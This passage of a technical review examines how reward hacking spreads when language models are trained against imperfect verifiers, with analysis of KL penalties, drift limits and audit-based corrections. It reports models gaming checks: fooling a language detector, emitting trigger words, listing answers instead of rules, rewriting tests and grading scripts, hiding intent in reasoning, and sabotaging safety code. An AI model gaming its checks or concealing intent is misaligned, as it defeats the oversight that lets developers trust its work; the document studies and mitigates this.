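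Random errors and consistent false rejections mostly delayed learning. When the check rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese. The OLMo model instead learned to add repeated English words, which made the language detector misidentify the language of its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

Results were worse when the check consistently accepted the same kind of wrong answer. When it passed any answer close enough to the right one, nearly every response was passing by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. When it passed any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model began writing imitation code with invented results, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

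The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one test, Egashira and colleagues restricted the wrong answers a check accepted to those on one side of the true value. The check then accepted fewer wrong answers, but the policy ended up less accurate, probably because the rewards pushed its answers consistently in one direction. This is a serious problem for setting a drift limit, because the check that was stricter by any simple count did more harm.

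Naturally occurring errors can do less harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP problems with no KL penalty. Some runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and others used an extended set of about 105 per problem. After 400 steps, the original tests had given 8.37 points more reward than the extended set, but the runs that used them were only 0.20 points less accurate on other problems, with an upper bound of 0.75.

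Of 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extended tests, 48% were wrong, and most of the others failed because of faults in the extended tests or time limits. But the mistakes had no common trigger. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. A policy that learned one of these mistakes would gain little on the next problem, unlike a policy that learned to write "python". With a larger model or a longer run, the policy might still find something to exploit.

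### Lists instead of rules

Some checks in ordinary use do have a common trigger. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and labels which ones run east. The model must find a rule that fits the labels, such as "a train runs east if it has a red car". The usual check applies the submitted rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the labels. A response that just lists the eastbound trains by name also passes.

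To catch such lists, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked the same response again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names does not. Out of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 answered 4 with an open or disguised list, and GPT-5 nano answered 368 that way. GPT-5 mini did so on none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Some responses hid the list inside something that looked like a rule. Models that the researchers believed had not been trained on verifiable rewards never did this.

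Helff and colleagues linked the behaviour to training in a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for 500 steps, one with each check. With the usual check, the training reward and the score for real rules rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score for real rules stayed flat, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. Using the renaming check instead almost eliminated the gap, with no change to the drift limit.

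### Hacks learned before reinforcement learning

A policy is more likely to find an error in its check if it has already seen someone exploit that error. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) sets up an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file containing the problem and its answer and the file containing the test. It is supposed to fill in the answer, but it can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test so that everything passes.

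Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then trained models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. They kept only examples that passed the test, and fewer than 200 of these (1.2%) were hacks.

After this training the models still almost never cheated, but reinforcement learning increased the cheating within 100 steps. Two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed no such increase. The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, where 38% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's passing solutions exploited the visible tests, up from 3% before any of this training.

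Removing the hacked examples before the same reinforcement learning kept cheating near zero throughout and gave the highest true score of any remedy tested. Filtering also keeps the hack out of the reference model, which matters because a penalty for drifting from a model that had learned the hack would help preserve it.

### Developers' accounts of gamed tests

Developers have reported similar behaviour in their own training runs. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write fast code for graphics processors. An early version, based on a 7-billion-parameter model, often copied the existing implementation it was supposed to improve. According to the developers, these hacks were often the only responses to earn a reward on problems too hard for the model. A stronger 32-billion-parameter model hacked more subtly, rewriting the easy operations and leaving the computationally intensive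 ones unchanged. The developers then gave zero reward to any response that used the existing library's functions.

Khalifa and colleagues summarize two accounts from larger laboratories. At OpenAI, an o3-mini model with access to both code and tests learned to rewrite grading scripts and override the functions that verified its work. Under further optimization, it kept cheating but hid its intentions when writing out its reasoning. At Anthropic, Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code in unrelated settings. These findings make the errors that a check accepts more serious, because the harm may spread beyond the task it covers.

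Measured rates at which models exploit their graders vary widely. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a grader for coding tasks gave an empty definition the same full reward as a correct solution, and the trained model's hacking rate reached 49.8%. In a test of 13 leading models on tool-use tasks, exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3%. Closing loopholes in the graders for those tasks cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate.

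These experiments give little direct evidence about the right β. Zhang trained without a KL penalty, and Helff and colleagues followed the standard Olmo 3 setup, which, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also omits it. Egashira and colleagues and Khalifa and colleagues list no KL coefficient among their training settings. None of these researchers repeated a run at several values of β.

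The formula for the optimal policy gives some idea of what a penalty could have done. Suppose the reference model cannot solve a problem but hacks the check once in 100 attempts. The optimal policy hacks the check 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1, 60% at β = 0.2 and 7% at β = 0.5. The same figures apply to correct solutions on a problem that the reference model never hacks but solves once in 100 attempts. A penalty heavy enough to suppress the hack would therefore also prevent the policy from learning to solve hard problems.

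## How pass/fail rewards spread wrong answers that pass

A verifier often accepts some wrong responses to a prompt along with correct ones, and a pass/fail reward gives every accepted response the same score. Whether the wrong ones spread depends on how often the reference model writes each kind, on the drift limit, and on details of the model and algorithm unrelated to correctness.

What counts as an accepted error depends partly on the developers' goal. If they want valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is an accepted error, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

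### A prompt with two ways to pass

Suppose on one prompt the reference model writes a correct response 2% of the time, a wrong response that the verifier accepts 0.5% of the time, and a response that the verifier rejects 97.5% of the time. A fifth of its passing responses are therefore wrong. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every passing response by exp(1/β), then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. At β = 0.25 the factor is 54.6, so the three weights become 109.2, 27.3 and 97.5. Dividing by their total gives probabilities of 46.7%, 11.7% and 41.7%.

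| β | Correct | Accepted errors | Rejected | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 0.5% | 97.5% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 12.7% | 3.2% | 84.1% | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 46.7% | 11.7% | 41.7% | 1.48 |
| 0.1 | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.2% | 3.67 |
| Approaching 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 3.69 |

Wrong answers make up 20% of the passing responses in every row, but the wrong answers that the check misses rise from 0.5% to 20% of all responses. Correct responses also become 40 times as common, so the policy is far more useful than the reference model.

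Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the distribution in the last row the *filtered model*, because one could produce it by sampling from the reference model and discarding every rejected response. The penalized optimum approaches it as β approaches zero. It is also the closest to the reference model of all the policies that always pass. To see why, write p₀ for the reference model's pass rate. The filtered model gives each passing response its reference probability divided by p₀, so for any policy π that always passes,

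KL(π, ρ) = KL(π, filtered model) + ln(1/p₀).

The last term is the same for all such policies, and the other term is zero only for the filtered model. In the example, ln(1/0.025) is 3.69 nats, so the ideal optimum is never further than that from the reference model.

### What a divergence budget can exclude

A policy that writes only the correct responses, in the reference model's proportions, has a KL divergence from that model of ln(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats. For a policy that writes only accepted errors, the divergence is ln(1/0.005), or 5.3 nats. A limit of 4.5 nats therefore allows the first policy but not the second.

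A cap on drift gives only limited protection against wrong answers that pass. A policy that always passes but is wrong half the time is 3.9 nats from the reference model, exactly as far as the policy that is always right. A cap of 4.5 nats allows an error share of up to 79%. All these policies receive the full reward, so a cap gives no reason to choose one over another. A cap is equivalent to a penalty only while it limits the reward, which it stops doing here above 3.69 nats. Beyond that point many policies tie under the cap, but under a penalty with any positive β the optimal error share is still the filtered model's 20%.

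On harder prompts, writing only accepted errors can require less drift than writing only correct responses. Suppose the reference model is correct 0.1% of the time and writes accepted errors 0.5% of the time. Writing only correct responses then requires a drift of 6.9 nats, while writing only accepted errors requires 5.3. With a limit of 4.5 nats, the highest-scoring policy passes 93% of the time and writes five accepted errors for every correct response. A limit of 6 nats would allow a policy that writes only accepted errors but not one that is always correct. A limit high enough to allow the always-correct policy on this prompt would also allow the all-error policy on the easier one.

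Developers usually apply one limit to the average over many prompts and monitor totals across all of them. Li and colleagues warn that such a total can mislead, because training changes how much each prompt contributes to it. If the two prompts above are pooled with equal weight, errors make up 32% of passing responses under the reference model, 39% at β = 0.25 and 52% as β approaches zero. The error share on each prompt stays the same, but the harder prompt, where most passing responses are wrong, accounts for more of the passing responses as training goes on.

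### Choosing β from a target pass rate

Dymetman suggests that developers choose a target pass rate m instead of choosing β directly. The coefficient that gives it is

β = 1 / [ln(m/(1 − m)) + ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)].

For a target of 90%, β is 0.45 if the reference model passes half the time and 0.23 if it passes 10% of the time. In the example, β is 0.17 for the easier prompt and 0.14 for the harder one. The same β therefore affects strong and weak reference models quite differently, which is another reason published coefficients are hard to compare.

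A target pass rate is easier to interpret than β, but it counts wrong answers that pass as successes. At a 90% pass rate on the easier prompt, the policy gives correct answers 72% of the time and wrong answers that pass 18% of the time. On the harder prompt, the figures are 15% and 75%.

### What happens with no penalty

With β = 0, every policy that always passes gets the same score, no matter how many different responses it writes or whether they are right. The policy that training reaches then depends on the path it takes. In Shenfeld and colleagues' idealized analysis, described earlier, training reaches the always-passing policy closest to the starting model, which is the filtered model. Ordinary gradient ascent can end at a different policy.

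Consider a model with only three possible responses, one of each kind, and a separate adjustable score for each. Li and colleagues and Moya and colleagues both work out how exact gradient ascent changes the balance between the two that pass. If their probabilities are π₁ and π₂ and the total pass rate is p, the log-odds of the first against the second change at the rate

(π₁ − π₂) · (1 − p).

The more common response becomes even more common. By the time the pass rate reaches 99%, the error share has fallen from 20% to 0.5% on the easier prompt and risen from 83% to 99.8% on the harder one.

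The comparison is between individual responses. Suppose correct responses to the easier prompt have a total probability of 2%, split evenly among 20 different solutions at 0.1% each, while the accepted error is one response with a probability of 0.5%. The wrong answer is then the most common response that passes, and the error's share of passing responses rises from 20% to 76%.

A penalty on drift from the reference model can therefore help or hurt. The optimal policy under this penalty keeps the reference model's mix of passing responses. In the three-response model, that would preserve correct answers that training would otherwise lose on the harder prompt, but also errors that it would otherwise remove on the easier one.

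### Why real models collapse onto a few responses

A real policy may be unable to represent the filtered model. It writes one token at a time, so to give every passing response the right probability, it must coordinate its choices at every point where those responses diverge. Memorizing a single response is much easier. Dymetman argues that a small β then encourages collapse, because the difference between two policies' scores is the difference in their pass rates minus β times the difference in their drift. At β = 0.01, one extra percentage point of pass rate offsets one extra nat of drift. A policy that nearly always writes one passing response can therefore outscore a varied policy that fails slightly more often.

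The response a policy collapses onto may be wrong. In the version of the easier prompt with 20 correct solutions, a policy that always writes the same correct solution has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference model, while one that always writes the wrong answer has a divergence of 5.3 nats. The KL penalty is smaller for the wrong answer because the reference model writes it more often than any single correct solution.

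Dymetman demonstrated the collapse in a model small enough to compute exactly. It wrote sequences of three symbols from a set of three, and a sequence passed if its first and last symbols matched. The policy chose the third symbol based only on the second, so it could not represent the filtered model. At β = 0.5, its most common sequence had a probability of 37%. At β = 0.2, three of the nine passing sequences together had 97% of the probability, although the filtered model gives about half its probability to the other six. At β = 0.1, a single sequence had 97%.

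Even a version with enough capacity to represent the filtered model collapsed when β was small, because steep early gains in pass rate pushed it toward a single sequence. Starting from a solution trained with a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially, which suggests lowering β in stages. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, and a large language model can represent far more distributions than this model can. But the prediction agrees with the loss of variety other researchers have measured after training with verifiers.

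KL(π, filtered model) can't be used to train a policy π directly toward the filtered model, because it is infinite if π gives any rejected response nonzero probability, as ordinary language models do. Forward KL, KL(filtered model, π), is finite and can be used instead. But even if π matched the filtered model perfectly, the share of wrong answers among passing responses to each prompt would be the same as in the reference model.

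### When the share of accepted errors grows

Moya and colleagues give a general condition for errors to spread when there is no penalty. They write p for the pass rate and q for the share of passing responses that are wrong, so the policy is correct with probability p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 40%, reward goes up and correctness falls from 40% to 36%. They prove that a run contains such a period exactly when, at some moment,

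p · (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) · (growth rate of p).

The left side is the correctness lost because more of the passing responses are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because more responses pass.

To find what makes q grow, they compare how training moves three groups of responses: correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability. This is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the group more common. The reward gradient points toward the two passing groups, in proportion to their shares, and away from the rejected group. The log-odds of an accepted error against a correct response therefore change at the rate

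p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖²].

The error share grows exactly when the bracket is positive. Its first term, which Moya and colleagues call correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour errors over correct responses. If those changes favour correct responses over errors, the term is negative and slows the spread. The other term, hack bias, is never negative. It tends to grow as errors spread, because errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share.

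In the three-response model, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so errors spread only if they make up more than half of the passing responses. The two terms sum to −0.6 on the easier prompt and +0.67 on the harder one. Other models have different thresholds. Moya and colleagues trained small policies to choose from a fixed list of responses to each of eight prompts. With an initial error share of 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

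The rejected responses also mattered. Moya and colleagues kept the starting error share at 30% and changed only the features of the responses that the verifier rejected. Correctness began to fall almost immediately in one setting and rose for the whole run in another. A developer therefore could not predict which would happen from the verifier's error rate alone, even if they knew it exactly.

### Errors that many prompts share

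Updating the policy on one prompt also changes its answers to other prompts, because the same parameters produce all of them. Li and colleagues isolated this effect with 64 multiplication problems. They had the verifier accept one wrong answer to each problem, which kept its error rate constant, and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the model's passing responses were wrong.

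When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training cut the error share to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64 problems, the error share averaged 16.0%, ranging from 2% to 56% across runs, and accuracy averaged 84.0%. At three times the learning rate, the shared error rose by 60 percentage points on average. When every problem had its own copy of the model, the results no longer depended on how widely an error was shared.

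Each problem where the verifier accepts a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give that answer on every problem, and each rejection makes it less likely. The size of each effect depends on how often the model gives the answer on that problem. Rejections therefore tend to outweigh acceptances when an error passes on only a few problems. This matters when developers choose which errors to fix. In another experiment, two repairs to the verifier removed equally many accepted errors, but at the higher learning rate, accuracy was 38 points higher after removing the shared error than after removing the scattered ones.

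Zhang's coding experiment, described earlier, is a natural example of scattered errors, which kept roughly their original share, as they would in the filtered model. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and it did not grow in a follow-up run to 800 steps. This happened without a KL penalty, and even though every rewarded program failed the extended tests in about 12% of the groups that had any. Samples drawn before training were good predictors of the problems on which such programs would be rewarded.

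Li and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why Zhang found no growth while Khalifa and colleagues saw cheating spread to most responses. The errors in Zhang's experiment were specific to particular problems, whereas editing the test file works on every problem. Nobody has measured the overlap in either experiment, so this remains a hypothesis.

### What the training record cannot show

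Developers cannot use the training record to tell when the error share is rising and tighten the limit in response, because the record does not show which passing responses are wrong. To prove this, Moya and colleagues compare two possible cases for the same run. The first can be any labelling in which some passing responses are correct and the rest are wrong, and the second swaps every label. The rewards are the same in both cases, so with the same random choices the two records are identical.

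Any method that uses only the record must therefore make the same guess about a given response in both cases, and the guess is wrong in one of them. Knowing that some errors exist does not help, because both labellings contain errors. No such method can guarantee fewer errors either, because an update that makes errors less common under one labelling makes correct responses less common under the other.

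These results concern guarantees that hold for every possible labelling. A method can still work on a particular task, and outside knowledge can rule out one of the two labellings. The renaming test for train puzzles did this by using the fact that a real rule does not depend on the trains' names.

### What a KL penalty guarantees

A KL penalty depends only on the policy and the reference model, so it has the same limits. The bound that Moya and colleagues take from Pinsker's inequality restricts how much the probability of accepted errors can change, but not whether it rises or falls. The bound is also loose in the example. At β = 0.25, the penalized optimum for the easier prompt has drifted 1.48 nats, so the bound allows the probability of accepted errors to rise by up to 86 percentage points, but it rises by 11.

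Moya and colleagues also give an example in which every response passes, so only the penalty can move the policy. If the policy already favours the correct response more strongly than the reference model does, the penalty moves the policy toward the wrong one.

### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues propose supplying the missing information through *audits*, in which a person or a more trustworthy check determines whether a response that passed is correct. Training can then subtract from each update a step in the direction that would make the errors found by the audits more common.

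This subtraction can also suppress correct responses, because correct responses and accepted errors depend on the same parameters. *Projected audit correction* first removes the part of the step that lies along the reward gradient, so the correction doesn't change how fast the pass rate grows at that moment. Every passing response is either correct or an accepted error, so any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct responses.

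If the audits cover every accepted error the policy produces, and the correction is stronger than the push toward errors from the reward, errors become less common and correct responses more common. Moya and colleagues also bound the error share over time:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · q(0) + D/(4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effectively it acts on errors, and D is the reward's greatest push toward errors. The initial share of errors decays exponentially, but if the reward keeps pushing toward errors, some share remains, and a stronger correction makes it smaller.

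The theory assumes a fixed verifier, fixed prompts, exact gradients and no false rejections. Answer matchers often violate the last assumption by rejecting some correct responses. Training then discourages those responses, and total correctness can fall even while accepted errors decline. The impossibility results still hold with false rejections, because the two indistinguishable labellings remain possible.

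### A test on a language model

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2-0.5B. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair, so a correct answer had twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right final pair but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward.

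The model was first trained on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. It was then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds with no KL penalty, using 320 sampled responses in all. The table gives averages over five runs on new prompts.

| Training | Responses audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
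| Projected correction | All that passed | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | A quarter of those that passed | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection | All that passed | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection | A quarter of those that passed | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the passing responses took about 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. Projection sped up learning but did not improve the final result. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it. The correction was strong, with each step at least as large as the ordinary update.

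The set-up made it easy for errors to spread. More than half of the passing responses were already wrong before GRPO began, and copying the hint passed on every prompt. A second starting mixture, also mostly errors, ended with 0.5% correct. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a common, shared error can take over, but it does not test the rarer, more scattered errors in Zhang's test suites. The audit labels were also exact, which is hard to achieve for long programs or proofs.

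Moya and colleagues did not run GRPO with a KL penalty, but the filtered model suggests the best result it could have achieved. If every prompt had the average starting mix, a policy at the penalized optimum with a small β would be correct about 44% of the time, far more often than with GRPO alone but far less often than after training with audits. Even reaching 44% might require a heavier penalty than developers normally use on checkable tasks. The filtered model is 0.36 nats from the reference model, and a policy that gives only wrong answers that pass is 0.94 nats away, so at β = 0.001 their penalties differ by only 0.0006 points of reward.

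## Methods that set the limit from measured reliability

Developers can use audits to help set the drift limit as well as to correct the direction of training. If they measured the feedback's reliability during a run, they could loosen the limit when the feedback stayed reliable and tighten it when it did not. Several published methods adjust β or the reward automatically, but most respond to something other than reliability.

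### Controllers that chase a target

The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to reach a target KL works in two steps:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e).

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the policy has drifted 9 nats and β is 0.1. The relative error is 0.5, which the rule cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. If drift stays that high, β doubles after 35 steps.

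The controller's purpose was to make runs with different random seeds comparable, and it does not measure how reliable the reward model is. If a developer swapped in a reward model that gave each response an arbitrary fixed score, the controller would still lower β until the policy had drifted 6 nats. The controller can enforce a drift limit, but the limit has to come from a separate measurement.

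Adaptive controllers can also fail to limit drift. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with an adaptive KL coefficient that started at 0.05. The reward began to fall partway through because the policy had drifted so far that the KL term outweighed the reward. According to Lambert, developers have since returned to a small fixed β or no penalty, and the training library TRL has removed its adaptive controller.

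*GuirlVG* (2025), on training a model to locate items in screenshots, multiplies the penalty weight β by the ratio of a response's reward to the highest possible reward, so that a stronger reward is balanced by a stronger penalty. With a pass/fail check, this would put the full penalty on every response that passes, correctly or not, and no penalty on any that fails.

### Raising β on uncertain batches

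A newer method appears to tie β to uncertainty directly. Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, combines two feedback loops for DPO. A slow loop raises a base coefficient when smoothed KL exceeds a target and lowers it when KL falls short. A fast loop then sets

β = base β · (1 + 4H),

where H is the entropy of the current batch, a measure of how unsure the policy is about it.

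The fast loop raises β so that the policy learns more, rather than less, from uncertain pairs. Let M be the policy's increase in the preferred response's log-probability over the reference model, minus the same increase for the other response. The DPO update's strength is proportional to β/(1 + e^(βM)). With a base β of 0.1 and H = 1, β becomes 0.5. This raises the update strength from 0.05 to 0.25 at M = 0, but lowers it from 0.027 to 0.003 at M = 10. A higher β therefore makes updates stronger at first but weakens them sooner as M grows, which is how the same coefficient can serve both loops.

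Chai trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 300 preference pairs for 120 steps. Two judge models preferred its responses to those of a model with a fixed β in 86.3% of comparisons, and removing the fast loop lowered the win rate to 80%. The gains are hard to interpret because all the runs used one random seed and the judges often disagreed. Against an earlier method that also varies β, the win rate was 91.3% with one judge and 63.8% with the other. The fixed β of 0.2 was the highest of the three values tried, so a higher one might have closed part of the gap. On a set of safety prompts, the judges preferred the untrained model about 70% of the time.

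One of Chai's own checks suggests that entropy does not measure label reliability. When a judge compared the responses to 90 prompts three times each, about 7% of its verdicts changed, with a similar rate at every level of entropy. This supports using entropy to find pairs the policy has yet to learn, but not to decide which labels to trust less.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) chooses β separately for each preference pair. It uses the probabilities that the policy and the reference model already assign to estimate how the policy would look under a slightly higher or lower β. This method also relies on the models' own behaviour and does not check whether the label is right.

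### Deducting for uncertain scores

Methods that come closer to measuring how far the reward model can be trusted leave β unchanged and lower the reward wherever the model's scores seem uncertain. They usually train several reward models with different random seeds, called an *ensemble*, and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues describe three rules that Coste and colleagues introduced for combining the scores: take the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

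Subtracting the variance of an ensemble's scores from their mean amounts to a drift limit that varies by response. Suppose two responses both have a mean score of 2, against 0 for an ordinary response. The scores for the first have no variance, while those for the second have a variance of 1, which reduces its score to 1. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the first response by e⁴, or about 55, and those of the second by e², or about 7.4. The second factor is the same as it would be with β = 1 and no deduction.

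The three rules are special cases of one formula, which Hahami and colleagues derive from the adversary described earlier:

effective reward = −β · ln(average of e^(−score/β)).

If eight members of a ten-member ensemble score a response 2 and the other two score it −2, the mean score is 1.2 and the minimum is −2.

| β | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
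| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.2 | −1.68 | −5.91 |

When the KL penalty β is high, the formula gives almost the mean of the ensemble's scores, and as β falls it approaches the minimum. Loosening the drift limit therefore increases the deduction for uncertain scores, so the policy can move far only toward responses that the ensemble agrees are good. The variance rule approximates the formula well at high β, but at low β it gives a score far below that of any member. With five members, the variance estimate also has a relative error of about 71%.

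### Results of uncertainty penalties

According to Hahami et al., Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. both found that reward model ensembles reduce reward hacking. Eisenstein et al. also found that ensemble members can share the same errors, and that taking the minimum of their scores can do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a later test of the mean-minus-variance rule, in which a 1-billion-parameter policy trained to summarize Reddit posts had a win rate of only about 6%. Replacing the three 410-million-parameter reward models with 1-billion-parameter ones did not help. The paper's own method, which suppresses particular updates where the reward model looks unreliable, had a win rate of 60%. It also reached a higher peak gold reward than any setting in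 a sweep of β. Raising β kept the policy closer to the reference model but restrained both good and bad changes.

Ensembles are expensive because every member has to score every response. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. The last layer of a reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, its embedding e, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The uncertainty of a score is

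b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where b is a constant and the matrix M summarizes the embeddings of the responses in the preference data. Suppose embeddings have just two dimensions, and 99 of the training responses lie along the first and one along the second. With the small constant that the method adds to M, a new response along the first dimension has an uncertainty of 0.10b and one along the second 0.71b. The reward model has seen many responses like the first and hardly any like the second.

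Subtracting this uncertainty from each response separately would be too pessimistic, because no single plausible set of output weights gives every response its lowest score. Zhang and colleagues instead train the policy against the plausible set of weights that gives it the lowest average score. They also measure the policy's score relative to a set of acceptable reference answers, so that caution does not push the policy's score below theirs. They report less overoptimization on dialogue and summarization, though they also kept an ordinary KL penalty. The theory assumes an infinitely wide network and a true reward that is close to a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. If a sound argument and a subtly wrong one have nearly the same embedding, the uncertainty will be low for both.

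None of these methods can detect an error that every member of the ensemble shares. If all the reward models give an invented citation a score of 2, the variance is zero and the policy gets the full reward. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share such mistakes. A deterministic check is the extreme case, because if it passes a wrong answer once, it will pass that answer on every run. A second check built on different rules can help, but it misses any error in the stored answer that both checks use.

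### Training for the worst true reward

A developer can also assume only that the proxy has a correlation r with the true reward, and train the policy for the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. Liu and colleagues did this in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, building on the correlation-based penalty weight of Laidlaw and colleagues.

To see how the worst case arises, rescale both rewards as in the earlier proof, but write the true reward as r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times an error that has variance 1 and no correlation with the proxy. If the policy raises the average proxy by P, the first part contributes rP. Drift can lower the average error by at most √(χ² − P²), because P² of the divergence went into following the proxy itself. The worst case is therefore

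rP − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²).

With r = 0.4, P = 1 and χ² = 4, the true reward could fall by 1.2 standard deviations. The earlier bound, which does not subtract P², allowed a fall of 2.1.

Liu and colleagues compared policies trained on this objective with ones trained on the chi-squared occupancy penalty, in the same five environments. They ran their experiments separately from Laidlaw and colleagues, so the baselines differ. The last two columns give the worst-case reward in standard deviations, with the reference policy at 0.

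| Environment | r used | Reference policy | Chi-squared penalty | Worst-case training | Worst case, chi-squared | Worst case, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Grid world | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
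| RLHF | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Worst-case training greatly reduced the possible loss in most environments, with slightly lower true reward in three of the five. The comparison of true reward favours the chi-squared penalty because the researchers chose the penalty's weight using the true reward, which a developer could not do. In RLHF, an ensemble of reward models reached only 16.12.

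However, every worst-case figure in the table is negative. The reference model itself would score 0, so all the trained policies did worse than the reference on the method's own objective. Either training fell well short of the optimum, or the estimates of drift were too rough for training to reach it.

The researchers also chose r by trying several values instead of measuring it, and the results depended heavily on the choice. In the traffic simulator, r = 0.3 and 0.4 gave higher true reward than the reference policy, and the other seven values from 0.1 to 0.9 gave lower. In the grid world, r = 0.1 gave a true reward of 0.13, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy. A low r should have kept the policy close to the reference, so this failure again suggests a problem with the training procedure.

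Trusted labels make it possible to measure r. Liu and colleagues suggest scoring a sample of the reference model's responses with both rewards and using the lower end of the confidence interval for r. If 200 responses give a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.68. The penalty weight √(1 − r²)/r is 1.33 at the estimate and 1.72 at the lower end, so sampling error alone could justify a penalty about 30% heavier. Such a sample would also miss very rare errors.

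### Auditing the current policy

Measurements on the reference model's responses go out of date as the policy drifts. Developers could reweight the old labels by π(y)/ρ(y), but n reweighted labels carry only about as much information as n/(1 + χ²) fresh ones. In the earlier jointly normal case, 200 reweighted labels are equivalent to 27 fresh ones after one nat of drift and fewer than 4 after two.

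Gupta and Joshi point out that almost every published error rate for verifiers comes from a fixed set of outputs, and warn that such rates may understate how often a policy learns to produce exploitable errors. Egashira and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers accepted by some of their faulty checks rose close to 100% during training. An audit therefore needs fresh samples from the current policy. Ziegler and colleagues did part of this in 2019, when they collected human comparisons between the policy and the reference model throughout training, but they used the comparisons to track progress, not to set β.

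With a pass/fail check, it is most useful to audit the responses that passed, because training reinforces them. Suppose developers draw 200 of these at random, examine each one carefully and find no errors. If a share q of passing responses were wrong, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at q = 1.5%. The developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 1.5%. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3/n when an audit of n responses finds no errors. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 responses without an error, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. Two errors in 200 would put the bound at 3.1%.

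With repeated audits, developers can use these bounds to adjust the drift limit. Suppose they will tolerate an error share of up to 5%. If an audit shows that the share is below 5%, they loosen the limit. If it shows that the share is above 5%, they stop the run and repair the check. If it shows neither, they leave the limit unchanged.

| Audits of 200 responses | Loosen | Hold | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
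| A single audit | 0–4 errors | 5–15 errors | 16 or more |
| Each of 20 audits | 0–2 errors | 3–20 errors | 21 or more |

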